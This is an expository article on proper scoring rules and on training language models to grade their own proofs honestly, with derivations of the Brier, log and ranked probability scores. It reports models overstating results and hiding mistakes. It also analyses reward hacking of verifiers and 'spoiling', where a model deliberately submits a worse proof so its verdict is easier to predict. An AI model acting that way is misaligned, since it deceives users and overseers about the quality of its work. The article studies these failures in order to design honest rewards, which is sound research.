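# Proper scoring rules and honest self-assessment of mathematical proofs

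## A model that grades its own proof, and what honesty means there

A language model can write a mathematical proof and then grade it, and whether that grade is honest depends partly on what its training rewards. Meteorologists, statisticians and economists have worked on a closely related problem since 1950. They use scoring rules, which are formulas that assign a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes. Self-grading is more awkward than weather forecasting because the model writes the proof whose grade it has to predict, whereas a forecaster does not make the weather.

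### Proofs in prose

A natural-language proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that should convince a competent reader that a statement follows from accepted facts. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Prose proofs have no such check, so mathematicians accept one when other mathematicians have gone through it and judged it correct, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes. Those judgements are sometimes wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI posted its model's attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on results they have proved but not yet published. OpenAI had thought the attempt on problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis from the community, as it reports in *Our First Proof submissions*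 (2026).

Much mathematical training avoids the difficulty by using only problems with a final answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the model samples several solutions and a program rewards each one whose answer matches a stored reference. This check is useless for a problem that begins "Prove that", because the problem already states the conclusion and every attempt, good or bad, ends with it.

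Even when a problem has a final answer to check, a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of around 16 percentage points between the two, though in its own tests the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts grade eleven models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model earned about 30 percent of the marks and most earned under 5 percent, at a time when leading models matched top human contestants in answer-only competitions. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in problem 5, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases rewards on a boxed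 answer.

### The verdict as a reward

Training on proofs therefore needs a grader that reads the argument. This grader, called a verifier, is a model that takes a problem and a proof and returns a verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three verdicts: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many proofs, the verifier grades each one, and an update changes the model's parameters to make output resembling the higher-graded proofs more probable. The update doesn't require the model to have access to the scoring formula or a goal of scoring well.

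Some of the mistakes verifiers make follow a pattern. Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as graders, and two inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. Later graders do much better. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grader, ProofGrader, was too generous by more than a point in 10.8 percent of cases and too harsh by more than a point in 12.2 percent, so the two kinds of error were about equally common. But when a proof rested on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated the error as missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the false claim invalidated the whole method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, explains that when nobody can compare a judge's reward with an independent source, errors that the comparison would expose become systematic. A model trained on that reward can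 then learn to write the kind of proof that the verifier overrates.

### Why a user wants an honest self-score

The user of a trained model often has no expert at hand to check a proof, only the model's own score. A model that revises its proof in rounds can use that score to decide when to stop, but a premature perfect score ends the work while the proof is still flawed. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) lists early claims of success, invented lemmas and hand-waved details among the usual failures of AI agents on hard research problems. Shao and colleagues use self-scores both to end refinement and to select the best of 32 attempts. If all 32 attempts got a perfect score, the scores would give no basis for choosing among them.

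In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model, and within days several had to be retracted or amended, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Readers of unchecked proofs like these would want to know which ones the model itself rated as less likely to be correct. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI signed by hundreds of mathematicians, warns of arguments that reviewers can hardly tell from correct proofs, as The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports. Models in the first round of First Proof overstated the results they cited, or buried a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. "The models are not very honest," the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving,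 mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

The organisers of First Proof responded by changing the marks for their third batch, in October 2026, so that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page or an admittedly partial result scored zero for correctness. First Proof (2026) says the purpose was to give systems a reason to output no answer rather than an incorrect one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that the rule counts the burden of reading a wrong proof as part of the evaluation. Siege, a skill for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems, scored zero on each and got three right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra got seven right. These results alone cannot show whether the negative marks caused Siege to decline problems, but the rule does show how marking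 can make it better to give no answer or admit a partial result than to submit a wrong proof.

### Paying for the proof and for the grade

An exam applies such pressure from outside. A training reward can build it in. Let the model produce a proof followed by a self-analysis, a written assessment of that proof which ends in a self-score $s'$. The verifier reads the proof and returns the verdict $s$. The reward then has two terms:

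$$R = \alpha \cdot s + \beta \cdot A(s', s)$$

The proof term, with weight $\alpha$, pays for a good verdict. The agreement term, with weight $\beta$, pays for a self-score close to the verdict: $A$ is largest when $s' = s$ and falls as the two move apart. For a feel of the numbers, take $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and let $A$ be 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A perfect proof with a self-score of 1 earns 1. A worthless proof with a self-score of 0 earns 0.2, and the same worthless proof with a self-score of 1 earns nothing. (These weights are only for illustration.)

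The model writes its self-score before the verdict exists, so it can only aim for a high expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. If the verdict will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the expected reward from the agreement term is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a self-score of 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for a self-score of 0.

A reward is incentive compatible if the honest report has the highest expected reward. This is a property of the reward formula, so training may still fail to find the best policy. But if a dishonest report has a higher expected reward, better optimisation makes dishonest reports more likely. The word "honest" in this definition also needs more care than it seems to.

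### An induction with a hole in it

Some pairs of points on a sheet of paper are joined by lines that never cross. The problem is to prove that five colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

The model tries induction on the number of points. The case of a single point is trivial. For the inductive step, the model first proves, correctly, that every such drawing contains a point with at most five neighbours. It removes that point, colours the remaining drawing with five colours, as the induction hypothesis allows, and puts the point back. If the neighbours use at most four colours, a colour is free for the point and the step works. If five neighbours have five different colours, no colour is left and the step fails.

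The theorem is true, and textbooks prove this last case by recolouring part of the drawing before putting the point back. The model noticed that its proof fails in this case and tried to repair it, but didn't find that argument. The submitted proof therefore has a known gap, meaning a flaw that the model itself has identified. A verifier that spots the flaw should give less than 1. It might give 0.5 if it treats the case as an omitted detail, or 0 if it treats it as a critical gap. A score of 0 is fairer here because nearly all the difficulty of the theorem is in that case.

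Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran the same three-stage prompt eight times on a recent theorem about sums and products of real numbers. Seven runs gave correct proofs. In the eighth, the model used 56,400 reasoning tokens in the final review, compared with an average of 17,400 in the successful runs. It still could not finish, and it named the unresolved gap instead of presenting a complete proof. A year earlier, Petrov and colleagues had found that the models they tested nearly always claimed success, except in two attempts by o3 on a single problem. One admitted failure in eight runs is weak evidence of a change, especially since Huang's opening prompt had asked the model to state every remaining gap precisely.

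A model that knows its proof has a gap faces two decisions, and the reward has to encourage the right choice in both. One is which proof to submit. The model could submit the induction with the gap visible, or write "the remaining case is similar" and hope the grader accepts it. It could also switch to six colours, where five neighbours can't use up all the colours and the induction works. That would be a complete proof of a statement nobody asked about, so the model could safely predict a verdict of 0. Submitting a worse proof on purpose because its verdict is easier to predict is called spoiling.

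The model's other decision is what to say about the proof, including which self-score to give and whether to mention the case where five neighbours have five different colours. A reward could treat this decision separately. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes a second output after its main answer. This output is rewarded only for honesty, and an admission in it does not lower the reward for the main answer. The two-term reward instead adds its terms together, and the choice of proof affects both.

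### Honest about what?

Suppose the verifier grades the proof without reading the model's self-analysis. The model is sure that its proof is incomplete, but it assigns probability 0.8 to the verifier missing the gap and returning a 1. What is the honest report?

Suppose a model believes its proof fails in one case but expects the verifier to give it a 1. Its self-score is honest about validity if it matches the grade the model believes the proof deserves, which is below 1. The self-score is honest about the verdict if it matches the grade the model expects from the verifier, which is 1. The model discloses the gap if its self-analysis names the failing case clearly enough for a reader to find it. Any of these can occur without the others.

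| Self-score | What the model writes about the failing case | Honest about validity | Honest about the verdict | Discloses the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | Names it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Below 1 | Names it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Below 1 | "Some steps could be clearer" | Yes | No | No |

A user deciding whether to trust the proof needs what the third row describes. The agreement term only compares $s'$ with $s$, so it rewards honesty about the verdict. It rewards honesty about validity only to the extent that the verifier is right. Neither term of the general formula depends on the text of the self-analysis, so a developer who wants disclosure has to add something that does.

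*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the kind of problem in the last row is more than a technicality, even though the number is right. Measures of calibration test whether claims made with 70 percent confidence come true 70 percent of the time, and a model can pass that test while its wording misleads: "The numbers align, but the language deceives." The essay is about how chatbots talk in general, but its point also applies to self-graded proofs. If a model gives its proof a low score with only a vague remark, the reader knows there may be an error but not where to look for it.

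A model can be honest in any of these senses and still be wrong. If the model had never noticed the failing case, it would have given itself a 1 in good faith. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It elicits a model's belief with one prompt and its statement under pressure with another, then scores honesty by whether the statement matches the belief and accuracy by whether the belief matches the facts. Among the models it tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest. So even if a reward makes a model honest, the user still depends on the model's ability to find gaps in its proof.

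The scale itself is also ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an uncertain agent can take a question about some quantity as a request for its best guess, its credence in each possible value, or the expected value, and that the definition of honesty has to change accordingly. Suppose a model thinks its proof is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. Its best guess could be 1 or 0, and its expected value is 0.5. But on the three-verdict scale, 0.5 means a sound proof with minor errors, which the model is certain its proof is not. Asking for a probability avoids this ambiguity. Let the model report a confidence $c$, its stated probability that the verifier will judge its work correct, and let $p$ be the probability it actually holds. The report is honest when $c = p$.

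## 1950 to 2011: scoring rules that make truthful reports optimal

Weather forecasters were the first to need a rule under which stating $c = p$ earns the best expected score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". A forecaster can often work out how various forecasts would affect his grade more easily than he can analyse the weather, so he may predict something he doesn't expect. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded on the squared distance between the probability and what happened.

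For each possible class of weather, his formula squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if that weather came and 0 if it didn't. The sum of these squares, averaged over all occasions, runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. With only two classes, rain and no rain, the two squares are equal, so the sum is $2(c-a)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability of rain and $a$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Halving the sum and reversing its sign turns the penalty into a reward, $-(c-a)^2$.

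Brier's example has ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones would have done best by stating a 0.3 chance of rain every time, which would have scored 0.42. Announcing "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, despite being right on seven of the ten occasions.

Brier's calculation of the best score covers a forecaster who repeats one forecast every day. John McCarthy, later the designer of the Lisp programming language, was the first to state the general property clearly, in 1956, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Write $S(c, a)$ for the reward when the forecaster states $c$ and the outcome is $a$. If she believes the event has probability $p$, her expected reward is

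$$E(c, p) = p \cdot S(c, 1) + (1-p) \cdot S(c, 0)$$

The rule is proper if $E(p, p) \ge E(c, p)$ for every $c$ and $p$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $c = p$.

For a proof, $a$ is 1 if the verifier judges the proof correct. The number $p$ describes the model's uncertainty about that outcome, and it can lie between 0 and 1 even though the proof is already written when the model states its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled outcome.

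Properness can also be defined without referring to belief, which helps when the forecaster is a model in training. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem about forecasting many cases, each with its own observable features. A scoring rule is proper exactly when reporting each case's true probability given its features always gives the best average score. For example, if 70 percent of a group of proofs that look alike to the model are correct, a confidence of 0.7 on all of them earns the highest average reward under a proper rule.

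### The Brier and log scores, derived

Under the Brier score, the model receives $-(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-c^2$ with probability $1-p$. Multiplying out the average and completing the square gives

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -c^2 + 2pc - p = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last part, $p(1-p)$, doesn't depend on the report. The rest is zero when $c = p$ and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the only optimal one, and a misreport lowers the expected score by exactly $(c-p)^2$. A small exaggeration lowers it very little. For example, stating 0.75 instead of 0.7 loses 0.0025.

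The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. It pays $\ln c$ if the outcome is 1 and $\ln(1-c)$ if it is 0, so the payment is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened. The expected reward is $p \ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$, and its slope in $c$ is

$$\frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c} = \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}$$

The slope is positive while $c$ is below $p$ and negative once $c$ is above it, so the maximum is again at $c = p$. Subtracting the expected reward of a report $c$ from that of the truth gives the cost of misreporting:

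$$p \ln\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true and the stated probabilities. It has no upper limit. A model that reports a probability of 1 and is wrong scores minus infinity, so practical training rewards use a truncated score.

A third rule, the linear rule, favors extreme reports, even though it looks as reasonable as the other two. It gives a score of $1-|c-a|$, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected score is $pc + (1-p)(1-c)$, or $(1-p) + (2p-1)c$. This is a straight line in $c$, so its maximum lies at one end. The best report is 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 when $p$ is below one half.

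Suppose a model estimates a 0.7 chance that its proof will be judged correct. The table gives the expected reward for several reports under these three rules and a fourth, the spherical score, which comes from psychology.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Log | Linear | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.580 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.660 | 0.729 |
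| 0.99 | −0.294 | −1.389 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| 1 | −0.300 | −∞ | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Suppose someone believes a proof has a 0.7 chance of being correct. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.21, while claiming certainty gives −0.30. Under the log score, reporting 0.7 gives −0.61 and reporting 0.99 gives −1.39. The linear rule isn't proper, because it gives 0.58 for the truthful report and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear score for the same reason, "despite its intuitive appeal", in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; published in a journal in 2007).

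There is more than one way to stop the linear payment from rewarding exaggeration. The spherical score divides the payment by $\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c)^2}$, which is largest for extreme reports, and this removes exactly the advantage of exaggerating. Brier's original sum, with its sign reversed, equals twice the linear payment minus $c^2 + (1-c)^2$ and a constant, so it makes the same correction by subtraction.

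The table also shows that proper rules can rank dishonest or mistaken reports differently. When the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, but 0.5 is better under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this difference doesn't disappear with more data, so a developer can't choose between proper rules on properness alone.

### Exam answers with stated confidence

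A multiple-choice test records which answer a student chose but not how sure she was. In the 1960s, several people found scoring rules for exams under which a student maximises her expected score only by stating her real confidence. Shuford and Massengill, in *Airman Qualifying Examination-66 Administered as a Confidence Test*, credit Toda in Japan, de Finetti in Italy, van Naerssen in the Netherlands and Roby in the United States with finding such rules independently. Educators had tried to measure confidence before, with poor results, and Shuford and Massengill report that every earlier attempt they examined had used either a vague scoring system or one that rewarded students for misreporting.

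In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) derived the necessary and sufficient condition for a scoring rule to make truthful reports optimal on questions with two possible answers, and gave a method for generating any number of such rules. They also covered questions where the student must supply the answer. Of all the early work, this comes closest to a model grading its own proof, because the student states her confidence in an answer she wrote herself.

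Shuford and Massengill tried the method on 61 airmen at Lackland Air Force Base in January 1968. After about an hour of instruction, the airmen took a 150-question test, marking each option with a letter from A for no confidence to Z for complete confidence. One airman gave a Z to 98 options, of which 87 were right, and an A to 430 options, of which 12 were right. All 61 were right more often on their Z options than on their A options. They differed a good deal in how well they knew what they knew. One was right on about 92 percent of his Z options, although his favoured answers overall were right only about 55 percent of the time, while another used the scale almost as if he were taking an ordinary test. Nobody took the test under an improper rule for comparison. The trial therefore shows that people can learn to use a confidence scale quickly, but it can't show that the scoring rule made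 them honest. (Shuford and Massengill's company was also developing materials for such tests.)

A proper rule makes honesty optimal for someone who wants the highest expected score. The weather bureau could ignore this assumption, but students taking an exam often want something else. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, quote a warning from the statistician Leonard Savage that a student competing for a single prize wants to maximise her chance of having the top score. Suppose two students both believe an answer has probability 0.7, and the Brier rule is used to score them on that one question. If one states 0.7 and the other claims certainty, the second has the lower expected score but wins the prize whenever the answer is right, which is 70 percent of the time.

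### The general condition

All of these rules fit one pattern. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct outcome and $g(c)$ the reward for an incorrect one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, state the condition for a smooth rule to be proper in this form:

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad \text{for all } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

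The expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be optimal, its slope with respect to $c$ must be zero at $c = p$, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$. This must hold for every $p$, because the rule has to work for every belief. Rearranging the equation gives the equality in the condition.

A zero slope could also belong to a minimum, and the inequality excludes that case. Call the common value of the two fractions $h(c)$, so that $f'(c) = (c-1)h(c)$ and $g'(c) = c\,h(c)$. Substituting these into the slope of the expected reward at any report $c$ gives

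$$p(c-1)h(c) + (1-p)c\,h(c) = (c-p)\,h(c)$$

If $h$ is negative everywhere, this slope is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so the expected reward rises up to the honest report and falls after it. If $h$ is zero over some interval, reports in that interval earn the same expected reward, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

For the Brier score, $f'(c) = 2(1-c)$ and $g'(c) = -2c$, so both fractions equal −2. For the log score, both equal $-1/(c(1-c))$. For the linear rule, $f' = 1$ and $g' = -1$, so the fractions are $-1/(1-c)$ and $-1/c$. These are equal only at $c = 0.5$, the only belief for which the linear rule doesn't penalize an honest report.

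### The curve of best expected scores

Savage gave the result a geometric form in 1971. For a fixed report $c$, the expected reward is a straight line in the true probability $p$, running from $g(c)$ at $p = 0$ to $f(c)$ at $p = 1$. Each report has its own line, and a forecaster with belief $p$ picks the report whose line is highest at $p$.

Let $G(p)$ be the height of the highest line at $p$, which is the best expected score a forecaster with belief $p$ can get. A curve formed by the tops of straight lines is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. The rule is proper if the line for each report $c$ touches the curve at $p = c$, because then the honest report gets the best expected score.

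The construction also runs in reverse. Draw any smooth convex curve $G$ and take its tangent at $c$. The heights of the tangent at the two ends of the interval give the rewards:

$$f(c) = G(c) + (1-c)\,G'(c), \qquad g(c) = G(c) - c\,G'(c)$$

Every convex curve produces a proper rule in this way, and a strictly convex curve, one with no straight stretches, produces a strictly proper rule. Differentiating the two formulas gives $f'(c) = (1-c)\,G''(c)$ and $g'(c) = -c\,G''(c)$, which is the earlier condition with $h = -G''$. So $h$ is at most zero exactly when $G$ is convex.

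For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$, a parabola that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. A claim of certainty corresponds to the tangent at $p = 1$, which is the line $p - 1$. At $p = 0.7$ the parabola is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.30, as in the table, so the misreport lowers the expected score by 0.09. Under any proper rule, the expected score lost by misreporting is the gap, at the true probability, between the curve and its tangent at the reported probability.

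Savage called his representation "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version. They also extended the theorem from forecasts of two outcomes to forecasts over essentially any set of outcomes.

### Why a user would care about the curve

Mark Schervish's 1989 representation connects the steepness of the curve to the decisions of people who read a forecast. Suppose a mathematician relies on a proof only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $q$, and that she loses $q$ by relying on a wrong proof and $1-q$ by discarding a right one. If the proof is right with probability $p$, her expected loss is $(1-p)q$ if she relies on it and $p(1-q)$ if she discards it. Relying on it has the smaller expected loss exactly when $p > q$, so $q$ is the right threshold for her.

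Other users have other thresholds. Schervish showed that a proper scoring rule adds up the losses of users at every threshold, with some weight $w(q)$ on each. When the proof is right, the users with thresholds above $c$ have discarded it. When the proof is wrong, the users with thresholds below $c$ have relied on it. The total losses are

$$\int_c^1 (1-q)\,w(q)\,dq \quad \text{and} \quad \int_0^c q\,w(q)\,dq$$

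With a constant weight of 2, these integrals equal the Brier penalties, $(1-c)^2$ and $c^2$. With the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, they equal the log penalties, $-\ln c$ and $-\ln(1-c)$. In general, the weight equals $G''(q)$, the curvature of the convex curve. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score's weight rises from 4 at a threshold of 0.5 to about 101 at 0.99. The log score therefore penalizes false near-certainty severely and would suit users who act only when they are almost sure.

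If all the weight is on the threshold 0.5, the score depends only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below 0.5. This rule is proper, since no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but a model with $p = 0.7$ gets the same score for reporting 0.6 or 0.99. A developer who wants reports that reveal $p$ needs a rule that puts some weight on every interval between 0 and 1.

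### Changes that keep a rule proper, and one that doesn't

A proper rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive number or add a term that depends only on the outcome. Once the proof is written, the proof term $\alpha \cdot s$ in a reward depends on the verdict and not on the stated confidence, so adding it to a proper agreement term leaves $c = p$ as the best report. This argument treats the proof as fixed, but the model also chooses which proof to submit.

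Dividing by something that depends on the outcome is a different matter. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's score with that of a fixed reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is always 0.2, and a single forecast earns 1 minus the ratio of its Brier penalty to the reference's penalty. The reference's penalty is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes errors in the second case sixteen times as expensive as before relative to the first. A forecaster with $p = 0.7$ now does best by choosing $c$ to minimise

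$$\frac{0.7\,(1-c)^2}{0.64} + \frac{0.3\,c^2}{0.04}$$

The answer is about 0.13. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but the example shows how a harmless-looking normalisation can remove the incentive to report truthfully.

### What a single grade reveals

In the scheme with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1, a model grades its own proof by giving a single self-score $s'$ rather than a probability. The way the agreement term measures the distance between $s'$ and the verdict $s$ determines what $s'$ reveals about the model's beliefs.

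Return to the induction proof that fails when five neighbours have five different colours. Suppose the model gives probability 0.40 to a verdict of 0, 0.25 to a verdict of 0.5 and 0.35 to a verdict of 1. These are the expected rewards for each self-score under three agreement terms:

| Self-score | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 1 minus absolute error | 1 minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
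| 0 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.475 | 0.538 |

Under exact match, the expected reward for a self-score is the probability that the verdict equals that score. Exact match therefore elicits the mode, the most probable verdict, which here is 0. Shuford and Brown make the same observation about ordinary multiple-choice tests, where one point per right answer makes it optimal to pick the answer that seems most likely.

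Absolute error elicits the median. Raising the self-score slightly reduces the error if the verdict is above the self-score and increases it by the same amount if the verdict is at or below it. Raising the self-score therefore lowers the expected error as long as the verdict is more likely to be above it than at or below it. In the example, the expected error is lowest at 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely of the three verdicts.

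Squared error elicits the mean. The expected squared error of a self-score $x$ is $(x - \mu)^2$ plus the variance of the verdict, where $\mu$ is the mean verdict. The best self-score is therefore $\mu$, or 0.475 here, and a model that must choose one of the three grades should choose the one nearest to $\mu$. For example, a model that gives probability 0.55 to a verdict of 0 and 0.45 to a verdict of 1 should report 0.5 under squared error but 0 under absolute error.

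These facts explain why the linear rule fails. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the mean is the probability $p$, while the median is whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely. The Brier score is a squared error, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting $p$. Because the linear rule is an absolute error, the best report at $p = 0.7$ is the median, 1.

Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) developed a general theory of which properties of a distribution a payment rule can elicit. Gneiting (2011) concluded that anyone who requests a single-number forecast should announce in advance either the error measure or the property of the distribution they want. Otherwise, a self-score of 0.5 could be a median, a rounded mean or a most likely grade.

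Even when the rule is announced, a single grade leaves out most of what the model believes. Under exact match, a self-score of 0 means that the model considers 0 the most probable verdict, but the probability it assigns to 0 could be anything from one third to 1. Shuford and Brown compare such restricted answers to a filter between student and teacher. When there are more states of knowledge than permitted responses, some states must share a response, and no one can tell which of them produced it.

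### Probabilities for three grades

The remedy is to ask the model for a probability for each grade. Suppose it states $r_0$, $r_{0.5}$ and $r_1$, which add up to 1, and believes the probabilities are $p_0$, $p_{0.5}$ and $p_1$. Brier's original formula already covers this case. The reward is minus the sum of three squares, one for each grade. Each is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the verifier gave that grade and 0 otherwise. By the calculation for two outcomes, the expected value of each square is $(r_j - p_j)^2 + p_j(1-p_j)$. All three are smallest only when every stated probability equals the one the model believes, so the rule is strictly proper. The log score also extends to three grades, with the reward equal to the logarithm of the probability stated for the grade the verifier gave.

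Neither rule accounts for the order of the grades. Suppose the verdict is 1, and two models had each given that verdict probability 0.6. The first put its remaining 0.4 on a verdict of 0.5, a minor error, and the second put it on a verdict of 0, a fatal error. The second model was further from the truth, but both receive −0.32 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the log score. Some meteorologists, including Edward Epstein in 1969, wanted rules that give credit for coming close.

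The ranked probability score does this by splitting the scale into two yes-or-no questions: whether the verdict is at least 0.5, and whether it is 1. The model's stated probabilities imply an answer to each, namely $u = r_{0.5} + r_1$ and $v = r_1$. The score applies the two-outcome Brier rule to both answers and adds the results:

$$-(u - a_u)^2 - (v - a_v)^2$$

Here $a_u$ is 1 if the verdict is at least 0.5, $a_v$ is 1 if the verdict is 1, and each is 0 otherwise. The model gets its highest expected score on each part only by reporting its true belief about that question, and $u$ and $v$ together determine all three probabilities, so the rule is strictly proper. The first of the two models now receives −0.16 and the second −0.32.

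Gneiting and Raftery discuss the continuous version, which applies the Brier rule at every possible threshold, and rewrite it in a way that shows what properness requires. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the stated distribution. With grades half a point apart, half the ranked probability score equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'| - \mathbb{E}|X - s|$$

The second term penalizes the model for the average distance between its stated distribution and the verdict. On its own, this penalty would discourage honest reports of uncertainty. In the induction example, honest probabilities would score −0.4675 in expectation, while complete certainty in a verdict of 0.5 would score −0.375. The first term offsets this by rewarding spread in the stated distribution. With that term included, the honest report scores about −0.234 in expectation, and certainty still scores −0.375 because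 a distribution concentrated on one grade has no spread.

A model that may name only one grade in effect puts all its probability on that grade. Up to a constant factor, the ranked probability score then reduces to absolute error, so the best choice is the median. Brier's three-grade score reduces to exact match, also up to a constant factor, so the best choice is the mode. In the induction example, such a model should give itself 0.5 if trained with the ranked probability score and 0 if trained with Brier's score.

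## 2009 to 2025: forecasters who can change the outcome they forecast

In 1956 McCarthy stated that the theory of scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij write in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

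A prover, meaning a model that writes a proof and then forecasts its verdict, breaks this assumption, because its choice of proof determines $p$.

### Why a score for the forecast alone invites spoiling

Suppose the reward is only the Brier score. An honest report on a proof with success probability $p$ has an expected score of $-p(1-p)$, so a sincere attempt at the five-colour problem with $p = 0.7$ scores −0.21 on average. If the model instead submits its six-colour proof, or a page of nonsense, and states $c = 0$, it scores 0, the highest possible Brier score. The model reports its confidence honestly in both cases, so a calibration test would not reveal that it failed on purpose.

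Other rules have the same defect. The table gives the best expected score for each submission.

| Reward for the forecast alone | Sincere attempt, $p = 0.7$ | Worthless proof, $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.21 | 0 |
| Log | −0.61 | 0 |
| Spherical | 0.76 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0.70 | 1 |

For strictly proper rules, this happens because the curve $G$ of best expected scores is strictly convex, so between its ends it runs below the straight line that joins them. A proof with an uncertain verdict therefore has a lower expected score than the better of certain success and certain failure. The Brier, log and spherical scores treat success and failure alike, so the two ends are equally high and certain failure scores better than any uncertain proof. A model can always write a bad proof, even when it can't get the same score by writing a perfect one.

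The incentive to write bad proofs is strongest on hard problems. The expected score, $-p(1-p)$, has slope $2p-1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the expected score from −0.21 to −0.16, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the score from −0.16 to −0.21. Training that moves in small steps would therefore tend to improve proofs of easy problems and worsen proofs of hard ones.

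### Principal-aligned scoring rules

Economists met this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a market on terrorist attacks may give someone a reason to commit one, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the principal, who is the party that wants the forecast. They characterise all proper scoring rules with this property. The principal in this setting only observes the outcome and pays accordingly, as Cai, Mahdian and colleagues (2018) note in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals*. A developer who sees the verdict and gives the reward is in the same position.

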